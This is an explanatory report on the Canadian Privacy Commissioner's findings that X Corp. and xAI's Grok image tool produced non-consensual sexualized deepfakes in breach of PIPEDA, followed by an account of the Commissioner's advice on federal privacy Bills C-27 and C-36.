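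X Corp.'s figure of 126 counts only posts that someone in Canada reported and that X then identified as illegal or non-consensual, so it does not indicate how many Canadians Grok depicted. xAI could not provide a figure for Standalone Grok because it had no reliable way to count.

Musk said around the time of the scandal that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). His statement does not rebut the Center's estimate, which counts sexualized images of children whether or not they show nudity.

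### Consent and the question of who makes the image

Both companies are American, but the OPC found that they had a real and substantial connection to Canada, so PIPEDA applied. X Corp. reported about 8.8 million daily users there in April 2025, and xAI about 1.3 million in February 2026. Both also have paying subscribers in the country.

Personal information under PIPEDA does not have to be true, so the law can cover fabricated images. The OPC treated a deepfake as the personal information of the person whose face is in it, because it appears to be about that person, even where Grok had invented the rest.

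The OPC then considered what kind of consent the companies needed. Its guidelines generally require express consent when the information is sensitive, when the use is unexpected, or when there is a meaningful remaining risk of significant harm. The OPC found that all three conditions applied. It generally considers information about someone's sex life sensitive. A person who posts a holiday photograph for friends does not expect a stranger to turn it into a sexual image, and someone else may have posted the photograph. The possible harms include psychological distress, lost employment and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images).

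The companies acknowledged that they had no process for obtaining consent from the people depicted, but argued that PIPEDA did not require them to obtain it. They said that the user who writes the prompt, rather than the companies, collects, uses and discloses the personal information, and does so for "personal" and "artistic" purposes.

In response, the OPC cited the companies' privacy policies, which state that xAI collects users' prompts and images and Grok's outputs, and that X Corp. collects posts and users' interactions with them. The companies also developed the tool, host it and offer it commercially. Although a user may have a personal purpose, the companies are running a business, and the OPC held them accountable for ensuring that the people depicted had given valid consent. The companies had not done so, and had therefore broken PIPEDA's consent rule.

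This answer is most convincing for @Grok, because xAI operates the account that publishes the picture. It is also sound for Standalone Grok, where xAI receives and processes the original photograph, even if the user later posts the result elsewhere. But the argument relies heavily on the companies hosting the tool, so it would be harder to apply to a developer that releases a model for people to run on their own computers, because that developer never receives the photograph.

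Holding the company responsible does not excuse the user. Dufresne told reporters that criminal law "can and should" deal with some of what users do, and welcomed Bill C-16, which would criminalize sexual deepfakes, according to Bryant, in *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*. He objected to relying on criminal law alone because a prosecution comes after the harm, whereas a company can prevent it. In July 2026, the German-language article *Grok-Skandal* reported that xAI had sued some users for making sexualized deepfakes. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, concluded that other developers may remain accountable for harmful or foreseeable misuse of their systems.

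### The appropriate purposes test

In addition to assessing consent, the OPC had to apply the appropriate purposes test, and the result depended partly on how it described the companies' purpose. The companies said they had never intended to generate sexualized deepfakes. The OPC instead examined the purpose of providing an image generation service capable of producing them, so the companies' intentions could not settle the question. It then applied four factors from a Federal Court case, *Turner v. Telus Communications Inc.*

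*Sensitivity.* The OPC had already found that sexualized deepfakes contain sensitive information, and this counted against the companies.

On legitimate need, the OPC accepted that both companies had a genuine business interest in offering an image generator, but not in offering one that allows sexualized deepfakes without consent.

The OPC thought the companies could have used less invasive means by building robust safeguards before launch, at comparable cost, while still giving users a tool for making and editing images. It provided no cost figures. xAI introduced its first blocks within two weeks of learning about the problem, which gives the OPC's argument some support. But the OPC was still not satisfied with the safeguards five months later, so it is less clear that effective ones would have been cheap or easy to build in advance.

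*Proportionality.* The OPC weighed the benefits of the service against the risk of harm, the lack of a consent process and the weak safeguards. It recognized that checking the consent of everyone in a picture may be impractical on a general-purpose social network or chatbot. However, the companies had created this difficulty by choosing what to build and release, so they could not use it to reduce their obligations. If they could not check consent, they had to prevent the images effectively, and they had not done so.

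The OPC concluded that the harm significantly outweighed the benefits and that the companies had contravened subsection 5(3). Canada's privacy regulators had predicted this use of the test in December 2023, when they listed intimate images made without consent among the likely off-limits uses of generative AI.

The finding does not make every image generator unlawful, although almost any of them might be able to produce a sexualized deepfake for a determined user. The safeguards make the difference, but the OPC set no numerical standard for them. Dufresne came closest to setting one at the press conference, where he said the number of deepfakes had to fall "to almost zero, if not zero". The OPC also limited its findings to sexualized deepfakes, so companies still do not know how it would treat other fabricated images of real people, such as a politician at an event that never happened.

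### What the privacy impact assessments missed

Both companies had carried out privacy impact assessments, and the OPC used them as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate.

X Corp. had assessed Aurora but did not add Grok Imagine to the assessment until March 2026, about eight months after Grok Imagine's release and well after the scandal. The updated assessment mentioned an incident response protocol without explaining what it involved. X Corp. claimed that the events of December proved the protocol effective, but the OPC disagreed.

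xAI had assessed Grok in general, but not @Grok. It argued that the account involved no new data processing and simply gave users another way to reach existing features. The OPC accepted the point about processing but considered the effect on privacy very different, because @Grok shows the picture to everyone who can see the thread. Most of the concerns were about images made in exactly this way.

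xAI had also foreseen that someone might use Grok for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Besides its general safeguards, it planned to limit the number of requests from people who had not logged in, so that it could trace and ban those who misused the tool. This might deter a few offenders, but xAI had not considered that a large number of users might do the same thing at once. It rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes as a "low" risk.

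### The five recommendations and the refused suspension

By the time the OPC made its recommendations, the companies had searched for and removed offending content, refined their automated filters, retrained safety staff and suspended some users. X Corp. said in March 2026 that these steps had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The OPC objected that X Corp. had not given the starting figure and that xAI had provided no measurements for Standalone Grok. It also considered the first technical blocks too late, as they came after a delay of more than ten days.

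Some independent evidence suggests a larger improvement. AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in close to 10 per cent of the images it sampled on 13 and 14 January, down from over half at the end of December. But minimal attire is only a rough indicator of a sexualized deepfake, and a smaller share of Grok's images could still be a very large number of images.

The OPC made five recommendations:

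1. Suspend Grok Imagine immediately on all of the companies' products until they could demonstrate that the safeguards were sufficient. They refused.
2. Within six months, develop and implement a formal process for anticipating and reducing other privacy problems in image generators and new products. The companies said that they already had such processes and were refining them, and promised an update in six months.
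3. Provide an independent audit of the safeguards every year, with statistics on their effectiveness, until the problem is fully resolved. They agreed.
4. Within six months, provide documents showing that they regularly look for deepfakes that get past the safeguards, without waiting for an incident. They agreed.
5. Within three months, report on improvements that xAI was already exploring, such as prominent warnings to users and better assessments before release. They agreed.

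They also committed to quarterly reports with statistics and supporting evidence.

The companies argued that a suspension was unwarranted because they had added further safeguards. xAI said it could now better recognize requests to remove or alter clothing, and better detect images of minors. It had stopped people without a paid subscription from making images in the Imagine tab of Standalone Grok, and it was testing a system that would take more account of a prompt's context.

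A suspension would also have stopped lawful uses of the tool, and the OPC had accepted that the companies had a legitimate interest in offering it. But the OPC asked for a pause only until the companies could show that their safeguards worked, and they had no convincing figures. Dufresne argued that a pause would also have given them a reason to fix the problem quickly. He acknowledged that the companies had refused and that he "can’t force them to do it", quoted in insauga's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026).

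The companies had accepted four of the five recommendations, but the OPC called the complaints well-founded without adding "conditionally resolved", a label it had used for OpenAI a month earlier. OpenAI had shown test results for its new filter, while X Corp. and xAI mostly described what they expected their measures to achieve. The OPC pointed to their use of phrases such as "will improve" and "aims to improve". Dufresne said that the companies had been collaborative but were still not complying with the law.

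### Developments since June 2026

If the deadlines run from the publication of the report, the companies' three-month update to the OPC was due by 11 September 2026, and the two six-month deadlines fall on 11 December. The first quarterly report should have arrived by the autumn, while the first annual audit may not be due until the middle of 2027. The companies promised to send these documents to the OPC but did not promise to publish them. None was public by early December, so outsiders cannot tell how many sexualized deepfakes Grok still produces.

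If the results do not satisfy Dufresne, he can go to the Federal Court, an option he described in June as "lengthy" and "expensive". There is no public sign that he has done so.

The companies face more immediate legal pressure in other countries. SpaceX, which became their parent company in February 2026, warned in April that investigations into the images could hurt its access to markets, The Star reported. These included investigations in Canada, Britain, Brazil and California.

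In California, a proposed class action accuses xAI, which SpaceX renamed SpaceXAI in July, of creating sexual deepfakes without consent. One plaintiff says she posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had used it to generate an image of her. The company has asked the judge to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and wants to move it to Texas, according to KQED. In November, Virginia and Oregon became the first US states to sue SpaceX over Grok's deepfakes, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). They allege that Grok's "spicy mode" produced sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent.

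## Dufresne's advice to Parliament, from Bill C-27 to Bill C-36

Dufresne could not order OpenAI, X Corp. or xAI to change anything, and only Parliament can give a federal regulator that power. He has commented on two bills to replace PIPEDA. The first, Bill C-27, died in January 2025. The second, Bill C-36, would create the enforcement powers he wanted but give them to a different regulator.

### The argument that privacy helps innovation

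Dufresne usually presents stronger privacy law as good for business as well as for the public. In the submission on Bill C-27 that he sent to the House of Commons on 26 April 2023, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2023) wrote, "Privacy is not a barrier to innovation". He reasons that people are more willing to use digital services when they trust the law to protect their information, and that a company that considers privacy at the design stage can use data without causing harm it later has to repair.

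Dufresne told the Commons industry committee on 19 October 2023: "Responsible AI must start with strong privacy protections" (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 090*, 2023). On 2 February 2026 he told the ethics committee that Canada should base its regulation of AI on a modernized privacy law, according to a summary by the law firm Carters, *AI Regulation Must Be Anchored in Privacy Law, says Privacy Commissioner* (2026).

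The usual objection to stricter rules is that they slow the adoption of AI, because a company that has to assess, document and explain each system will launch it later and at greater cost than a competitor in a country with fewer rules. Dufresne's testimony partly answers this objection, in that companies know what they have to do and why they are spending money on it if the law requires a privacy impact assessment and the regulator explains what it should contain. He compared these assessments to the safety checks that airlines make before every departure.

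The comparison implies that checks take time. Airlines accept the delay partly because few people would board an unchecked plane, but AI users have been much less demanding. ChatGPT became hugely popular while OpenAI was, according to regulators' later findings, breaking Canadian privacy law. The argument from trust therefore works better as a reason for companies to want clear rules than as a prediction of what consumers will do. Dufresne does not rely on it entirely. In its submission, the OPC accepted that privacy and commercial interests may in rare cases conflict unavoidably, and said that privacy should then prevail.

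### What Bill C-27 contained

The government introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022, the day the House of Commons approved Dufresne's nomination, so he had no part in drafting it. An earlier attempt at reform, Bill C-11 of November 2020, had died when Parliament was dissolved for the 2021 election. Bill C-27 would have enacted three statutes:

- The Consumer Privacy Protection Act would have replaced the privacy rules in PIPEDA. The Commissioner could have issued binding orders and recommended fines.
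- The Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal Act would have set up a tribunal to decide on those fines and to hear appeals from the Commissioner's decisions.
- The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) would have regulated AI systems.

AIDA focused on "high-impact" systems, which the government would have defined later by regulation. Those responsible for such a system would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased results. Harm meant physical or psychological injury, damage to property, or economic loss. The minister would have enforced the Act with the help of a new AI and data commissioner, so Dufresne would have regulated the personal information in an AI system but not the system itself.

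The OPC considered the bill an improvement on both PIPEDA and Bill C-11, and Dufresne called it a step in the right direction. He also asked for 15 changes.

### The recommendations that matter for AI

His first recommendation was to recognize privacy as a fundamental right. The bill's English preamble referred to privacy "interests", while the French version referred to a right. When a court weighs a person's privacy against a company's commercial needs, an interest is easier to outweigh than a right. Members of Parliament objected that a preamble has no legal force of its own. Dufresne agreed that the purpose clause was more important and wanted the words "fundamental right" there too. He cited a Federal Court of Appeal decision involving Google, in which the court had looked to PIPEDA's purpose clause for Parliament's intent.

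He also asked Parliament to require privacy impact assessments for high-risk activities. AIDA would have required an assessment of other risks, but its definition of harm did not include loss of privacy. A developer might therefore have had to check whether a hiring system discriminated against women, but not whether it collected too much information about applicants. Dufresne told the industry committee that this was a significant gap, and cited a September 2023 OECD report in which G7 members ranked threats to privacy among the three greatest risks of generative AI.

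Requiring assessments would not alone have prevented the Grok scandal, because X Corp. and xAI had both carried out assessments. The requirement would be more useful if a regulator could also reject an inadequate assessment and order the company to fix the product.

Bill C-27 would have given people a right to an explanation of an automated prediction, recommendation or decision only if it could have a significant impact on them. Dufresne wanted companies to explain all of these on request, along with any profiling. Under the bill, someone refused a loan could have asked for the reasons, but someone shown different advertisements because a system had classified them as likely to be in debt might not have been able to. His version would have covered both people, but would also have required many more explanations of trivial matters. A practical weakness of the bill's narrower right was that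 a person may need an explanation to find out whether the impact was significant.

The fourth recommendation concerned fines. Bill C-27 listed the violations for which the tribunal could impose a penalty, but it left out violations of the appropriate purposes test. Dufresne pointed out that both Quebec and the European Union allow fines for such violations. The ChatGPT and Grok cases strengthen his argument, because the OPC found violations of this test in both, and neither would have carried a fine of its own under the bill as drafted.

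Some of the OPC's more general recommendations also affect AI. PIPEDA requires a company to specify its purposes explicitly, and the OPC warned that Bill C-27 would have let companies rely on vague ones such as "improving customer experience". This could have benefited developers of general-purpose models. The OPC also objected to a clause that would have let a company refuse to delete someone's data if it was going to delete the data eventually under its retention policy, because a company with a very long retention period could have refused almost every request.

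### The industry committee hearings of 2023

Dufresne presented the 15 recommendations to the Commons industry committee in late September 2023 and returned on 19 October. Between the two hearings, on 3 October, François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible for the bill, sent the committee a letter about amendments he was prepared to make. Dufresne counted four of his recommendations among them:

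- explicit recognition of privacy as a fundamental right;
- stronger protection of children's privacy;
- more flexibility for the OPC to settle cases through compliance agreements, which could include financial penalties;
- more cooperation between regulators.

The concessions were less certain than this list suggests. Rick Perkins, a Conservative member, complained that the minister had promised eight major amendments without giving the committee the text. Dufresne had not seen the text either, only the letter.

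Dufresne used his opening statement in October to press five points that the letter had not settled. Three were the assessments, the explanations and the fines for inappropriate purposes. He also objected to letting the government create exceptions to the law by regulation without showing that they were necessary. He thought this would leave companies and the public uncertain about the rules and could weaken privacy without a vote in Parliament.

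The remaining dispute was about the proposed tribunal. Dufresne said it would add a fourth layer of review to the complaints process and make cases slower and more expensive than in the provinces or most other countries. He said Parliament could keep the tribunal but send its appeals to the Federal Court of Appeal, skipping one court. Or it could drop the tribunal and let the OPC impose fines itself, subject to review by the Federal Court.

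A tribunal has some merit because it separates the body that investigates a company from the body that punishes it. But court review also protects companies from an unfair regulator, and the Facebook case has already taken more than eight years without the added step of a tribunal. Dufresne's second option was simpler, and he noted that it was the most common model in comparable jurisdictions.

### His requests after the bill died

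Bill C-27 was still in committee when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, which ended all unpassed government bills. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) pointed out that this delayed PIPEDA's modernization for a second time and left Canada without a broad federal AI law.

Dufresne continued to ask for the power to issue orders and impose fines, and used his own cases as evidence. In one, the OPC recommended that Aylo, the company that owns Pornhub, stop publishing videos without the consent of everyone in them, and Aylo refused. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Dufresne told the ethics committee that he had to take the company to court, which uses up time and resources, and that Canadians remained unprotected in the meantime. A similar case arose in June 2026, when X Corp. and xAI refused to suspend Grok's image generator.

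### What Bill C-36 would change

The government introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026, four days after the OPC published its Grok findings. The bill would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act and remove the privacy rules from PIPEDA, which would become the Electronic Documents Act. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, Evan Solomon, the minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation, presented privacy as a foundation for responsible AI innovation and public trust. Dufresne had been telling Parliament much the same thing for three years.

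In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36*, Dufresne (2026) said he was pleased that the bill included many of his recommendations. He named the recognition of privacy as a fundamental right, the best interests of children, mandatory privacy impact assessments and stronger enforcement powers. He did not mention fines for inappropriate purposes or explanations for every automated decision.

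The bill also drops the tribunal, as Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* notes. The regulator could issue orders and impose administrative monetary penalties itself. This structure matches the second option Dufresne proposed in 2023, except that the regulator would not be the OPC.

| | PIPEDA | Bill C-27 | Bill C-36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | OPC | OPC, with a tribunal | Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission |
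| Binding orders | Only from the Federal Court | From the OPC | From the commission |
| Fines | No administrative monetary penalties | Up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, imposed by the tribunal; up to C$25 million or 5% for certain offences | Up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, imposed by the commission; up to C$25 million or 5% for certain offences |
| AI rules | None specific to AI | AIDA, and a right to an explanation of significant automated decisions | No separate AI statute; rules on automated decisions within the privacy law |

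The lack of a law like AIDA matters less for privacy than for other risks. A mandatory privacy impact assessment would fill the gap Dufresne found in AIDA. But AIDA would also have required developers to deal with bias and physical harm even where a system used no personal information, and a privacy law is poorly suited to that.

### The dispute over the new commission

Bill C-36 would transfer the OPC's responsibility for the private sector to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. The same body would enforce Bill C-34, the government's online safety bill, whose measures include a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. The Department of Justice's *Bill C-34* (2026) calls this body the Digital Safety Commission.

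The OPC would continue to oversee federal institutions under the Privacy Act. Dufresne (2025), in *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, described his mandate as covering both that act and PIPEDA. If a government department used a company's chatbot to answer questions from the public, he would still oversee the department, but the commission would oversee the company.

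In his first statement on the bill, Dufresne "welcomed" the proposals that matched his advice but only "noted" the transfer, and promised to send Parliament his views after analysing the bill. Critics outside his office may find it easier to argue against the transfer, because he has an obvious interest in keeping his office's powers.

One is David Loukidelis, British Columbia's information and privacy commissioner from 1999 to 2010, who enforced the province's private-sector privacy law after it took effect in 2004. He considers the change an unnecessary risk, as the title of Law Bytes' *Episode 275* puts it. The podcast's host, law professor Michael Geist, introduced the interview by describing widespread concern among Canadian privacy experts.

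OpenMedia, a digital rights group, makes the most detailed objection, which is about the new commission's independence. The Privacy Commissioner reports to Parliament. According to OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36*, the commission would instead be appointed by cabinet and report to Solomon, whose job also includes attracting foreign investment in AI. A single member would be responsible for privacy. The group supports the bill's stronger rules on consent and deletion but calls the bill as a whole a "wolf in sheep's clothing". It also argues that no comparable democracy merges its privacy and safety regulators like this. Britain and Australia, for example, have a separate regulator for each.

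The commission would be less independent than the Privacy Commissioner, but the difference is smaller than the campaign suggests. The Privacy Commissioner also depends on a minister's portfolio for funding, and a body can report to a minister without the minister deciding its individual cases. The CRTC, Canada's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, has members appointed by cabinet but makes its own decisions. However, the commission would have to investigate companies that its minister is trying to attract, and the public might reasonably doubt a decision in those companies' favour even if nobody had interfered.

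Solomon's argument about trust is a better reason for Canada to pass a new privacy law than to take enforcement away from the OPC. The transfer has a practical advantage, because privacy and online safety often overlap. A sexualized deepfake of a teenager on a social media platform raises both issues, and a single regulator could deal with the platform in one case. Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* reports that some experts have praised the plan. But two regulators could also cooperate, as Dufresne already does with his provincial counterparts, and the previous minister had accepted a recommendation that regulators cooperate.

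The two aims can also conflict. To keep children off social media, a platform has to determine its users' ages, which may mean collecting more personal information from everyone. If separate regulators disagree about how much collection is acceptable, they will probably do so publicly. A single commission might settle the question internally, giving others less chance to object.

Delay is another problem. Geist expects the new law to take effect only around 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). Until then, the OPC would presumably keep enforcing PIPEDA with its present powers. Dufresne's seven-year term ends in June 2029, so if Geist is right, Dufresne may leave office before the transfer happens.

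The commission would also need time to prepare. Geist (2026), in *Regulator First, Rules Later*, counted roughly 50 important decisions that Bill C-34 leaves to cabinet and to a commission that does not exist yet. When asked in the House what a platform would have to do to be exempt from the ban for under-16s, Marc Miller, the culture minister, replied that the government first needed a regulator to draw up the guidelines. Leaving technical details to a specialist body is sensible, but Geist's objection resembles Dufresne's complaint about Bill C-27, that the government wanted to settle too much by regulation after Parliament had voted.

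### Where the two bills stand

As of early December 2026, Bill C-36 appears to have made no progress since its introduction. Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026) showed it at second reading in July, before any debate. Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, expected the autumn session to decide the bill's outcome, but no news reports of a second-reading debate have appeared since.

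Bill C-34 is further ahead. The House began its second-reading debate on 21 October and then sent the bill to the Canadian Heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). Rachael Thomas, a Conservative opposition member, said there were "big questions" about how much authority the regulator would have (Collins, 2026, *MPs eager to move forward on C-34*). The committee was still hearing witnesses on 1 December, when Miller and Geist appeared.

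These hearings also matter for Bill C-36 because they concern the commission that would take over private-sector privacy. According to Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC*, OpenMedia used its appearance to ask for a more independent commission. If the committee agreed, it could answer part of the objection to the transfer before the House debated the privacy bill. But the Liberals have a majority, so the critics will probably have to persuade the government.

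Dufresne also told members of Parliament on 1 December that Bill C-34 could coexist with a separate Senate bill to keep minors away from online pornography, according to *Privacy commissioner offers support for C-34 coexisting with Senate pornography bill* (Collins, 2026). He does not yet appear to have published the recommendations on Bill C-36 that he promised in June.
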